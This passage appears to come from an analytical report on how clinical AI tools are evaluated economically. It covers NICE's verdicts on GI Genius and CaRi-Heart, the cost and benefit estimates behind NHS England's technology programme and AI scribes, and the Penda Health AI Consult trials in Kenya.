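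Two teams could therefore accept the same trials and still disagree about whether the software saves money. York Health Economics Consortium's *Publications* page lists a November 2026 model of GI Genius that simulates individual English patients with symptoms. Such a model can follow each person through repeat colonoscopies and count several polyps at once. But it would still need an assumption about how many cancers the extra polyps found would have caused, and that assumption largely determines the result.

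Medtronic objected to the conditional verdict, arguing that GI Genius had better evidence than stroke software that NICE had recommended for routine use on the basis of mostly retrospective studies. NICE replied that it has no fixed evidence threshold, and that more trials of the overall detection rate would not settle whether AI prevents cancer. The reply is sound for GI Genius, because the overall detection rate is a doubtful surrogate for cancer prevention however many trials measure it, but it does not explain why NICE recommended the stroke software.

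The companies now have to organise and fund the missing studies, and NICE will contact them every year to check progress. In its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies*, NICE prefers randomised trials for measuring effects. The priorities are detection rates by type and size of polyp, cancers that appear after colonoscopy, and changes in patients' later care. NICE says a study of cancer rates with ENDO-AID is under way.

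Four years is probably too short to show whether the AI reduces cancer. Under the assumptions above, reliably detecting even the optimistic 14% reduction would take a trial of about half a million patients and years of follow-up. In 2030 the committee is more likely to have good figures on advanced adenomas, a better surrogate. NICE has advised hospitals to allow for a change in its recommendation when they negotiate the length and price of their contracts. Short contracts would limit hospitals' losses if the results are poor.

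### CaRi-Heart, from research only to routine use

About 300,000 people in England each year have a CT coronary angiogram, a scan of the arteries that supply the heart, usually because of chest pain. Doctors use it mainly to look for narrowed arteries. NICE's *CaRi-Heart for predicting cardiac risk in adults with suspected coronary artery disease* (2026), which set the terms of the assessment, reports that about 81% of people in a large UK group had no obstructive disease. Clinics usually reassure these patients and discharge them to their GP, but some go on to have heart attacks.

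CaRi-Heart analyses the same scan, so the patient needs no extra test. It measures changes in the fat around the arteries that indicate inflammation, which can make fatty plaques rupture and cause a heart attack. The software combines this with the amount of plaque and risk factors such as age, smoking and diabetes to estimate the patient's chance of dying from heart disease within eight years. Staff at Caristo Diagnostics, the University of Oxford spin-out that makes CaRi-Heart, run the analysis and return a report within 48 hours.

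NICE first assessed the product by the early route in 2023. In NICE's *CaRi-Heart for predicting cardiac risk in suspected coronary artery disease*, the committee restricted it to research "while treatment strategies to reduce coronary inflammation and cardiac death are identified". A doctor could learn that a patient's arteries were inflamed, but it was unclear what to do next. The committee also wanted research on how the software might change patients' outcomes.

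NICE reopened the question in November 2025 (*Review decision*, 2025) and moved the product to the routine-use route. The American regulator authorised the software in July 2026, according to ConsultantLive's *CaRi-Heart Receives FDA De Novo Authorization for Coronary Inflammation*. NICE scheduled committee meetings for August and October and the final guidance for 2 December. It recommended CaRi-Heart that day for people who have the scan after chest pain, according to *Groundbreaking AI technology that predicts heart attack risk approved for NHS use*, published by the NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre, one of the backers of the research behind the product.

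### The projection of 129 fewer deaths per 5,000 patients

Alongside the announcement, the Oxford team that developed the technology estimates that it could prevent 12% of cardiac deaths among people who have the scan. *NHS Approves AI That Predicts Heart Attacks a Decade in Advance* (Faisal, 2026) gives the team's absolute numbers. Dividing each by the stated percentage gives the number of events the model predicts without the software.

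| Event | Prevented per 5,000 patients | Stated reduction | Implied number without CaRi-Heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac death | 129 | 12% | 1,075 (21.5%) |
| Heart attack | 96 | 11% | 870 (17%) |
| Stroke | 22 | 4% | 550 (11%) |
| Heart failure | 68 | 4% | 1,700 (34%) |

In the model, more than a fifth of the patients die of heart disease and about a third develop heart failure. Four in five have no obstructive disease, so rates that high are very unlikely within eight or ten years. The model must therefore cover decades, probably until the patients die, while the newest validation study followed its 19,110 patients for a median of 6.7 years.

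Faisal also reports a national figure of about 7,740 deaths prevented every year, which is the same forecast multiplied by 300,000 scans. The deaths prevented by one year's scans would be spread over the following decades, so England would reach 7,740 a year only after using the software for that long.

National figures also suggest that the model's starting risk is too high. If 21.5% of the people scanned in England each year eventually died of heart disease, each year's patients would account for about 64,500 deaths. NICE's document gives around 63,000 deaths a year from coronary artery disease in the whole UK. The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, because cardiac deaths include other conditions. But the forecast comes close to implying that everyone who dies of coronary disease has had one of these scans, and many people die of a first heart attack without ever seeing a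 cardiologist.

The model also predicts that more cardiac deaths than heart attacks will be prevented, although statins, the main treatment in the model, save lives largely by preventing heart attacks. This could be because the model counts a fatal heart attack only as a death.

### Whether acting on the score helps

Predicting deaths accurately doesn't prevent them, so a score's value depends on what doctors do with it. In an NHS pilot with more than 1,600 patients, doctors started a statin or raised the dose for about half after seeing the CaRi-Heart score. The pilot results include no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of these patients would have had the same prescription anyway. Some probably would have, because the ordinary scan already shows plaque.

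For the forecast to hold, those prescriptions would need to have a large effect. If the half whose treatment changed included 80% of the people who would otherwise die of heart disease, the new treatment would have to cut cardiac deaths among them by 15%. If it included only 50%, the cut would have to be 24%. Patients would also have to keep taking the drugs for decades.

NICE's experts said that the ordinary scan already provides information on calcium and plaque that could guide prevention, but that doctors use it inconsistently. NICE compared CaRi-Heart with this inconsistent current practice. If hospitals routinely offered statins to everyone whose scan shows plaque, they could get some of CaRi-Heart's benefit at no software cost. The software would then add value mostly for patients with inflamed arteries and little visible plaque.

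There is a reasonable case for the recommendation on heart scans, although it looks generous beside the one for colonoscopy. Trials have established that statins reduce heart attacks and deaths, so the doubt is about how many more people get them because of the score. In colonoscopy, nobody has shown that removing the extra small polyps prevents many cancers, so the treatment itself may do very little for the extra patients.

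An ICER for CaRi-Heart depends mainly on the doubtful forecast that it would prevent 129 deaths per 5,000 patients. Suppose each prevented death gives a patient 3.5 QALYs twenty years from now, which is about 1.75 QALYs after discounting. If the forecast is right, the gain is 0.045 QALYs per scan. At £20,000 per QALY, the NHS could then pay up to £900 a scan for the software, the extra drugs and the appointments. If the true effect were a tenth of the forecast, the limit would be £90.

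A randomised trial could narrow that range. Hospitals would run the software on every scan but show doctors the results for only a randomly chosen half of the patients. If 4% of patients would otherwise die of heart disease within five years, a trial of about 50,000 people, the number England scans in two months, would have a good chance of detecting a 12% reduction in those deaths.

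## England's £10 billion technology programme and AI note-taking

NICE's committees compared the bowel and heart software with the care that patients already get. England's largest current investment in clinical AI rests instead on an estimate of total benefits. In *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, published on 4 July 2026, NHS England set out how it would spend up to £10 billion on technology over three years and put the total benefits at £41 billion over a decade.

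Two AI products were prominent in the announcement. One is a triage tool in the NHS App that asks patients about their symptoms and directs them to a GP, a pharmacy, A&E or self-care. The other is the ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts notes for the clinician to check. The NHS calls it ambient voice technology and is introducing it first in hospital outpatient appointments.

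### What the £43 billion consists of

In August 2026 NHS England published a breakdown, *Estimated impact of the £10 bn investment in NHS’s technology*, and raised the total to £43 billion by March 2036.

| Programme | Estimated benefit | Number of separate benefits | Confidence in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-facing services, such as the NHS App | £15.9bn | 71 | 20–95% |
| Frontline productivity, including scribes | £15.3bn | 36 | 2–30% |
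| Joined-up care, including a Single Patient Record | £5.7bn | 49 | 5–70% |
| Core infrastructure (awaiting final approval) | £4.8bn | 19 | 30–90% |
| Federated Data Platform | £782m | 43 | 20–70% |
| Operational data and decision support | £739m | 38 | 10–90% |
| Cyber security | £135m | 5 | 60% |

The confidence percentages reduce each benefit before it enters the total, so a £100 million benefit with 10% confidence counts as £10 million. The UK government's *Estimated impact of the introduction of the single patient record* makes a similar adjustment for one saving from shared prescription records, applying 50% confidence to an assumed 5% saving.

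No benefit in the frontline productivity programme had a confidence rating above 30%, so the £15.3 billion total must have been at least £51 billion before adjustment for confidence. If the average rating was 15%, the unadjusted total was £102 billion, and each percentage point of confidence adds about £1 billion to the adjusted total.

Discounting uncertain benefits this way is sensible if the percentages are about right. The Treasury wants public bodies to base such adjustments on how far off their past forecasts were. NHS England relied on experienced project assessors and workshops, although it had inherited a relevant record from the earlier national IT programme. Most of that programme's forecast benefits had still not been achieved at the final count.

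The timing of the benefits raises the same problem. Digital Health's *DHSC and NHSE internal plan pledges £7.4bn digital investment* (2026) reported on an unpublished March plan that forecast productivity benefits of £8.2 billion over four years and £36.8 billion over ten. Nearly four-fifths of the ten-year benefits would therefore come after 2030, when most of the money will have been spent.

Dividing £43 billion by £10 billion gives a return of more than four to one, but that compares ten years of benefits with three years of spending. Hospitals pay for scribe licences every year, and the August breakdown contains no costs. It also lists at least one item that is hard to call a benefit. With better records, GP lists would no longer include patients who have moved away, so the NHS would pay practices less. NHS England would gain what the practices lose, and under Treasury rules such transfers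 should cancel out.

*Bayesian Analysis of AI-Driven Cost Savings in UK and Australian Health Care* (Sarkar, Drovandi and Reddy, 2026) estimates the UK's annual savings from AI in radiology, workflow and staffing at $949 million, or about £750 million. The frontline productivity programme's claimed annual savings are about twice that, but they also cover things other than AI, such as faster connections. The paper's model leaves out the cost of licences, integration and training, and uses only three or four studies for each of the three areas. The paper also cites earlier estimates that 50% to 57% of health AI deployments miss their intended results.

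### Staff hours and QALYs at Treasury prices

Most of the £15.3 billion is the value of staff time saved, which NHS England calculates by multiplying the hours saved by the hourly cost of the staff involved. It treats all these productivity savings as non-cash-releasing because nobody plans to cut posts or agency spending. The cash savings come mainly from wasting less medicine and from cheaper computer hosting.

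An hour of saved staff time can go to patients or come off the wage bill, but ministers sometimes describe it as if it could do both. Pye (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reports that the chancellor, John Healey, announced a review of NHS productivity and AI in October "so staff can spend time with patients, not admin", as part of a digital overhaul meant to reduce spending.

Each business case follows the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending. Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), officials add up costs and benefits in pounds for everyone who lives in the UK, including households and businesses, whereas NICE counts health effects and the costs to the NHS and social care. The Green Book values a QALY at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices, as a Treasury minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025), compared with the opportunity-cost estimate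 of £13,000 used in the earlier examples.

Suppose a project costs the NHS £10 million and gains 300 QALYs.

- Treasury method: 300 × £70,000 = £21 million of benefit, or £11 million more than the cost.
- HTA: £10 million ÷ £13,000 = 769 QALYs displaced, for a net loss of 469.

The project also fails NICE's usual test for digital products because it costs £33,333 per QALY. The Treasury's method gives a different result because it values each QALY gained at a generous £70,000 but counts NHS spending at face value. If officials also valued the 769 QALYs displaced by that spending at £70,000 each, the project would cost £54 million and fail both tests.

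Valuing a QALY at £70,000 is reasonable for a law whose costs fall mostly outside the health budget. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) gives the example of raising the legal age for buying tobacco, where the health department valued a gain of about 6,000 QALYs at £417 million. The £70,000 figure is much less suitable when the money would otherwise pay for health care such as hip replacements.

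The Treasury's method also gives more weight than NICE's to benefits that arrive late. The Green Book discounts health by 1.5% a year and NICE by 3.5%, so a QALY gained twenty years from now counts as 0.74 of one today under the Green Book and 0.50 at NICE.

A NICE model can also be more favourable to a tool than a Green Book appraisal. If the triage tool saved a GP practice £2 per request but took each patient an extra fifteen minutes, a NICE model would record a £2 saving. A Green Book appraisal should also count the patient's time, and might reject the tool.

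The Green Book, which does not claim to do what HTA does, warns officials to use benefit-cost ratios only to compare ways of meeting the same objective. A business case can therefore show that one plan for digital notes is better than another, or than carrying on as now, but not that the money would do more good there than in a hospice.

### The argument over evidence

The BMJ Group editorial *AI might help the NHS—but we need to build the evidence* compares the programme with how the NHS treats new medicines. A drug needs regulatory approval and a NICE assessment, and the health service expects randomised trials before it adopts the drug widely. The editorial argues that decisions on this scale should also be transparent and based on evidence.

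Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, who write the newsletter Trust the Evidence, looked for the studies behind the July announcement and found little. NHS England had reported that a trial of the triage tool at a Sussex GP practice with 23,000 patients cut the number of people queuing on the phone by 29%. Heneghan and Jefferson could find no public evaluation showing how this reduction was measured, whether the practice had changed its staffing, or whether the improvement lasted. NHS England plans to offer the tool to more than 200,000 people within a year and to every user of the app by April 2028.

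A shorter phone queue is also a surrogate outcome. An assessor would want to know how often the tool sent a patient with a serious illness to a pharmacy, and how often it sent someone with a cold to A&E, compared with the practice's receptionists and GPs.

NHS England acknowledges that it is less confident about innovative services such as scribes and AI triage, "for which the evidence base is weaker", but says that patients expect it to adopt them quickly. It also argues that the Treasury's methods demand unrealistic certainty from digital projects before they start, citing the UK government's *Performance Review of Digital Spend* (2025).

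That review supports the defence only in part. Officials told its team that business cases for innovative projects, including generative AI, often require detail that nobody has yet. But many of the senior officials and finance directors the team consulted thought the existing approval process suited large programmes, which would include the £10 billion one. The team also found that most business cases for digital projects contain no agreed measures of whether the projects worked.

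The review proposes staged funding, in which a project gets more money as it demonstrates progress. This is close to a NICE conditional recommendation, and it addresses the complaint about certainty while still requiring evidence. For scribes, it would mean releasing money department by department as results came in. NHS England has promised periodic updates to its estimates, but has not said what result would make it stop.

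A survey of NHS trusts and local health boards found that 70% of the 14,848 digital technologies it covered, all in use, lacked the documented safety assurance that the law requires, according to BMJ Group. The organisations that answered averaged about one full-time clinical safety officer each. Any AI product that needs regular checking will add to that officer's work, and licence fees don't cover the cost.

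### What the trials of AI note-taking found

Scribes have better evidence than the triage tool, including two randomised trials published in the United States in 2025. Both measured effects on clinicians.

Lukac and colleagues, in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomised 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to use Nabla, Microsoft's DAX or their usual way of writing notes. Over two months, doctors using Nabla cut their note-writing time by 9.5% compared with the control group, with a plausible range of about 2% to 17%. Doctors using DAX cut theirs by 1.7%, which could easily be chance.

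The doctors used the scribes in about a third of visits. If all of Nabla's saving came from those visits, it cut the time spent on each note in them by nearly a third. But doctors probably chose the visits where they expected the software to help most, so using it in every visit would not triple the saving.

Afshar and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, studied 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin's health system. All of them eventually got an AI scribe made by Abridge, with start dates assigned at random. With the scribe, they spent about half an hour less a day on documentation and reported less exhaustion. As with the German apps, knowing they had the software may have influenced their questionnaire answers, but the time saving does not depend on those answers.

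NHS pilots report larger effects. Emergency clinicians at St George's Hospital in London saved an average of 47 minutes a shift, according to NHS England, enough for each to see one more patient. A study led by Great Ormond Street Hospital found that clinicians using AI scribes spent nearly a quarter more of their time with patients. According to the study, giving the software to 11,000 A&E clinicians could make room for more than 9,000 extra consultations a day.

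Heneghan and Jefferson describe the Great Ormond Street work as a service evaluation, not a large randomised trial. A pilot can attract keen volunteers, and without a randomised control group, some of the saving may be due to quieter shifts or better staffing. The two claims also conflict, because a doctor who looks at the patient instead of the screen spends more time with that patient, which is probably better care but leaves no extra time for the next one.

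Doctors have to find and correct the scribe's mistakes. In the UCLA trial they reported that the notes occasionally contained clinically significant errors, most often omissions. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease and colleagues, 2026) surveyed British GPs. They reported clear gains in efficiency but worried about accuracy, especially in complex or multilingual consultations. *Reclaiming the primary care consultation for patients and clinicians* (2025) reports little evidence on cost, training or real-world effects in general practice, and raises the same concern about accuracy for patients who are not native English speakers. These patients are also more likely to be missing from a pilot's averages.

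American financial results for AI scribes need particular care because US insurers generally pay more for a visit when the notes show it was complex. A scribe that records more of the conversation can therefore raise a clinic's income even if the doctor sees no more patients. The clinic can count this income as a return on the licence, but for the health system it is a transfer from the people who pay premiums, and it does not improve health unless the fuller notes improve care. English buyers should leave it out of their estimates.

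### How much of a saved hour becomes care

Pricing saved hours at their wage cost assumes that staff use all of them productively. In York Health Economics Consortium's *Does saving healthcare professionals’ time really save money*, the economist Rachael MacDonald gives the example of a technology that costs £25,000 a year and frees 1,500 hours of nursing time, worth £75,000 at £50 an hour. The apparent saving is £50,000. If nurses can put only a third of those hours to use, the saving disappears, and if they can use none, the buyer loses £25,000.

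Short fragments of saved time are the hardest to use. Two minutes a day for every nurse in a hospital add up to many hours, but no nurse can treat another patient in two minutes. An uninterrupted hour for a few clinicians could support an extra clinic. MacDonald adds that output may not rise in proportion to workload, since staff working at 90% of capacity could get more done than staff at 100%.

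The Health Foundation, a British charity, asked clinicians what they would do with one extra hour. The most common answer was direct patient care (27%), followed by reducing overtime (17%) and quality improvement (13%). Others would catch up on paperwork or take a break. These are shares of clinicians, not hours, but if 27% of the nursing time in MacDonald's example went to patients, the technology would lose £4,750 a year. Reducing overtime would save cash only where the employer pays for overtime.

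### A worked example for scribes

The value of a scribe can be worked out as follows:

Net health benefit = (hours saved × share turned into care × QALYs produced per hour) − (licence and checking costs ÷ threshold)

The example below uses invented costs. A clinician works 200 days a year, and an hour of their time costs the NHS £100. If an hour of care produces as much health as £100 of average NHS spending, it yields £100 ÷ £13,000 = 0.0077 QALYs, or nearly three days of full health. The scribe costs £1,500 a year per clinician: £1,000 for the licence and £500 for training, integration and audits of the notes. The trials' time figures already include the time clinicians spend correcting drafts.

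The UCLA rows assume two hours of note-writing a day. The last column uses the 27% figure from the Health Foundation's survey as the share of time turned into care.

| Source of the time saving | Minutes saved a day | Hours saved a year | Share that must become care to break even | Net QALYs per 1,000 clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA trial, DAX | 2 | 7 | More than all of it | −101 |
| UCLA trial, Nabla | 11 | 38 | 39% | −36 |
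| Wisconsin trial, Abridge | 30 | 100 | 15% | +92 |
| St George's pilot | 47 | 157 | 10% | +210 |

Whether a scribe is worth buying therefore depends on which study applies, and probably on which product a hospital chooses. NHS England plans to favour scribes built into hospitals' record systems over standalone ones, according to Digital Health's *NHS backs rollout of integrated AVT as part of £10bn tech funding*. That should make integration cheaper but, as with the Epic sepsis model, easy installation doesn't show that a product works.

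Unusually, the cost-effectiveness threshold cannot change these verdicts. The saved hours and the licence are both NHS resources, so a higher threshold shrinks the gain and the loss by the same proportion. The verdicts depend on the share of hours turned into care and how much good each hour does. An extra hour of a doctor's time may do very little if patients are waiting for something else, as with the chest X-ray patients who waited weeks for a CT scan. Extra consultations also lead to extra tests and prescriptions, which the example leaves out.

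On the figures in the Nabla row, the scribe would pass a simple version of the Treasury's test, because it frees 38 hours worth £3,800 for £1,500, a ratio of 2.5. If the benefit is multiplied by 30%, NHS England's highest confidence percentage for this programme, it falls to £1,140 and the scribe fails. The low percentages may therefore already allow for freed minutes that nobody can use, in which case the £15.3 billion figure is more cautious than it looks. NHS England has not published what each percentage covers, so outsiders can't check this.

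Uncorrected errors could turn the gains in even the favourable rows into losses. If the 1,000 clinicians each write 15 notes a day, they produce three million a year. The Wisconsin row's gain of 92 QALYs would disappear if, compared with notes that clinicians write themselves, about one more note in 33,000 contained an error that deprived a patient of a year of full health. No trial so far could detect harm that rare. The time saving and the uncorrected errors are also linked, because clinicians who sign drafts without reading them save the most time.

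The main benefit may be to staff. If scribes make exhausted doctors less likely to resign, the NHS saves the cost of replacing them, and preventing a few resignations could pay for many licences. The Wisconsin result makes this plausible, but a trial lasting months can't show whether fewer doctors resign. *Digital morphine* (Segal, Allen and colleagues, 2026) calls scribes symptomatic relief for a broken system. An assessor could respond to that criticism by also comparing scribes with asking clinicians to write shorter notes, which would save time too and needs no licence.

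NHS England could settle much of this during the roll-out. It can't install scribes everywhere on the same day, so it could choose at random which outpatient departments get them first and compare those with the departments still waiting. The outcomes to measure are patients seen per clinic, the time staff go home, resignations, and errors in a sample of notes that independent clinicians check against the recordings.

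## A language-model adviser in Kenyan primary care

AI Consult, a tool tested in clinics in and around Nairobi, checks clinicians' decisions, whereas an AI scribe only records them. The tool sends the clinician's notes to a general-purpose language model from OpenAI and shows a warning if the model finds a likely mistake. The model costs about four cents a patient, so even a tiny health gain would justify it. It is harder to tell whether patients benefit and how much the tool adds to spending on staff, tests and referrals.

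Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics and about 400,000 visits a year, built AI Consult into its electronic records. Its patients mostly see clinical officers instead of doctors. Clinical officers have three years of training and a supervised year in practice.

### How the tool interrupts a visit

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Whenever an officer finishes typing in a key field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, with instructions that include Kenyan guidelines and Penda's own protocols. If the model finds no problem, the officer sees a green tick. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can ignore. A red pop-up marks a serious concern, which the officer must acknowledge before going on, but the officer can still keep the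 original decision.

Penda had to experiment with the timing of the feedback. In 2024 officers had to press a button to get it, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to change it.

### The 2025 study

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the other half, the software ran silently and stored the warnings it would have shown. Korom and colleagues compared 20,589 visits to officers with the tool and 18,990 to officers without it.

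108 doctors counted errors by grading the written records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits, without knowing which officers had the tool. OpenAI recruited the doctors, 29 of whom were from Kenya. The rates below are calculated from the reductions reported for the study's main period, which began on 1 March.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
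| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The graders found a treatment error in about half of visits even with the tool, partly because they could mark down a treatment plan for leaving out advice to the patient. They also agreed with one another only modestly more often than chance. A bigger worry is that they judged notes, and AI Consult prompts officers to write fuller ones. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care, though officers with the tool also prescribed fewer wrong medicines.

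The tool had little effect on diagnosis and treatment until Penda's managers pushed officers to use it. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been due to chance, and officers left red warnings unresolved nearly as often as colleagues who couldn't see them. Penda then coached the officers and showed each one how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, compared with 40% among colleagues who couldn't see the warnings.

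Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the call. Patients' behaviour may also be a poor guide to quality. Those who graders judged had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

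Staff reported two deaths as safety concerns, one in each group, and the software had produced red warnings for both patients. One was an infant with low oxygen, whose officer may never have seen the warnings. The other was a young adult with chest pain, whose officer did not have the tool. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School told TIME that a study of thousands of real patients set a powerful precedent.

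### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a more independent trial. The trial randomised 103 officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

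The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as the patient returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Six family physicians registered in Kenya judged the cases without knowing which group each patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the clinics' shares of patients differed between the groups. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, supplied 23% of patients in the AI group and 9% in the control group. The trial's best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a range from 13 fewer to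 one more.

The panel rated officers' notes much higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis were 74% higher. But the trial found no improvement in the use of antibiotics for fever or the care of malaria, high blood pressure or child malnutrition. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports the better decisions in its headline and the unchanged outcomes further down.

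Two features of the trial made a benefit hard to find. Its designers chose a sample size that could detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, an optimistic target for a tool that had cut treatment errors by 13%. The trial also began in the same clinics four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the control group had probably just spent eleven weeks with the tool. The earlier study suggests that officers learn from the tool's warnings, since the share of visits that triggered a red warning at the first check fell from 45% to 35% over those weeks.

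The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. It judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the officer's choice about whether to follow the advice was not justified in 72% of cases.

### What one more year of health costs in Kenya

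Most poorer countries lack an estimate like England's, which came from detailed local accounts. In *Country-Level Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds*, Woods, Revill and colleagues (2016) started from the English figure of £12,936 per QALY and scaled it by national income. In 2013 Kenya's income per person, adjusted for price levels, was about a sixteenth of Britain's. If the cost of producing a QALY rises in proportion to income, Kenya's figure would be a sixteenth of England's. If it rises with the square of income, Kenya's would be 1/256 of England's. At market exchange rates, these two assumptions give the range of $32 to $519 per QALY in the working-paper version.

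That range uses no data on what Kenyan health spending achieves. It assumes that Britain is typical, and that the cost of a QALY varies with income in the same way as people's willingness to pay for safety. Any error in the English figure also carries over, so if the newer York estimate of about £8,300 is right, the Kenyan range falls by about a third.

Ochalek and colleagues used four methods to estimate how health spending affects death and illness in each country. They measured health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which count healthy years lost to illness and early death, so averting one DALY is roughly the same as gaining one QALY. *Modelling the cost-effectiveness of introducing subsidised malaria rapid diagnostic tests* gives the average of their four results, in 2017 dollars per DALY averted, as $630 for Kenya, $521 for Ghana, $115 for Uganda and $84 for Madagascar. Across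 poorer countries, the estimates range from $59 in Guinea-Bissau to $17,058 in Costa Rica, according to *Accounting for country- and time-specific values in the economic evaluation*.

Kenyan researchers tend to use a higher threshold. *Modelling the cost-effectiveness of essential and advanced critical care for COVID-19 patients* (Kairu, Were and colleagues, 2021) used $908 per DALY averted and attributed it to Woods and Ochalek, although it is higher than both figures given earlier. *Cost-utility analysis and budget impact of policy options for kidney replacement therapy* (Nyokabi, Chaikledkaew and colleagues, 2026) also used $908. All of these thresholds are far below the one to three times national income per person that the World Health Organization once recommended.

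### Four cents for the model, and the rest of the bill

The table below adds up the possible costs of AI Consult per 1,000 visits. The $40 for the model comes from the trial, and the 3.4 extra minutes per visit come from the 2025 study. The other prices are mostly assumptions: $60,000 a year for engineers and coaches, 10 cents a minute for an officer's time, and a $5 laboratory test for one extra patient in 20. The last row adds one extra hospital admission at $125, Kairu and colleagues' figure for a severe COVID-19 case on a general ward.

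| Costs included | Cost per 1,000 visits | QALYs needed at $630 each | QALYs needed at $32 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | $40 | 0.06 | 1.3 |
| + engineers and coaches | $190 | 0.30 | 5.9 |
| + officers' extra time | $530 | 0.84 | 17 |
| + extra tests | $780 | 1.24 | 24 |
| + one extra admission | $905 | 1.44 | 28 |

Counting only the cost of the model, the tool is cost-effective at $630 per QALY if it adds 33 minutes of full health per visit. Saving a young child's life gains about 25 QALYs after discounting, so saving one such life a year across all of Penda's visits would be enough. Counting every cost in the table, of which the model is only 4%, the tool would have to save one child's life in about every 17,000 visits, or 23 a year.

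Avoided errors can be valued in the same way. The 2025 study implies 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits, so avoiding one costs 56 cents for the model alone and about $12.60 in total. To break even, each avoided error would have to be worth about eight hours of full health in the first case and a week in the second. A week is a lot to expect from avoiding an error that may only be a missing piece of advice.

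The trial estimated five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If a typical failure means one more week of feeling moderately ill, preventing five would gain about 0.02 QALYs, which is worth less than the cost of the model alone. The case for AI Consult therefore depends on whether it prevents rare, serious harm or saves money elsewhere.

The tool may reduce spending on care. Agweyu and colleagues found that antibiotic spending was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool. This saving is nearly four times the cost of the model, but less than the combined cost of the model, engineers and coaches. The analysis was not planned in advance. The saving goes to patients and insurers, while Penda pays for the software.

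The trial costed medicines but not tests or referrals, which are the most likely source of extra spending. In the 2025 study, graders found that officers missed important tests in fewer visits, so officers were probably ordering more tests. Peter Brodeur, a Harvard researcher who has tested AI on hospital records, told Fortune (2026) that such models tend to suggest unnecessary tests, which can do more harm than good. The extra staff time, though, may be smaller than the table assumes. In the trial, the median visit took 11 minutes in both groups, and any increase was plausibly no more than a minute.

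### A product that changes during the trial

Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly. By the time the trial's results appeared in June 2026, the model was out of date. OpenAI reports that its later model o3 scored twice as high as GPT-4o on HealthBench, a test of how well models handle health questions. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a benchmark for one point in time and expect newer versions to do better.

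NICE has commissioned advice on this problem. In *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment*, Hill, Pulsford and colleagues (2026) warn of "evidence decay", in which a sound study gradually stops describing the product in use. They recommend that NICE tie its guidance to a particular version, set-up and use, and state in advance which changes would trigger a review. Companies would also submit a plan for testing and announcing updates. Hill and colleagues think NICE could tie guidance to versions after some piloting, but that the companies' update plans would take longer to introduce.

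Penda could check a new model more cheaply than with a new trial by using silent mode, running the model in the background on the same visits as the old one and having doctors grade the cases in which the two disagree. This would show whether the new model misses more serious problems or raises more false alarms, but not whether officers respond differently to its warnings. A large change in the number or wording of warnings would therefore still need a live comparison. Results from Penda also may not hold at other clinics, as hospitals found with the Epic sepsis model.

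The second difficulty is that the tool has many uses. An assessor of a cancer drug can look up what happens to patients with that cancer, but Penda's patients include babies with fevers and adults with back pain. Most will recover whatever the officer does, so any benefit to the few who are seriously ill barely changes the average outcome. A single-purpose tool is easier to judge. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of Smart Triage, a data-driven pediatric sepsis triage platform* assesses software that helps Ugandan health workers identify children with sepsis, and compares its cost with an opportunity-cost threshold of $174. An assessor could build similar models of AI Consult for a few dangerous conditions that have effective treatments, but would miss any benefit to patients with other conditions.

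The comparator also varies from place to place. Agweyu and colleagues report that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. At Penda, the alternative to AI Consult is a clinical officer working without it, and managers already audit that officer's work. Simple computer reminders and other improvements had earlier raised Penda's compliance with guidelines from 40% to over 90%. The tool might help more in a rural clinic without such support, but that clinic may also lack the tests and medicines that the model recommends.

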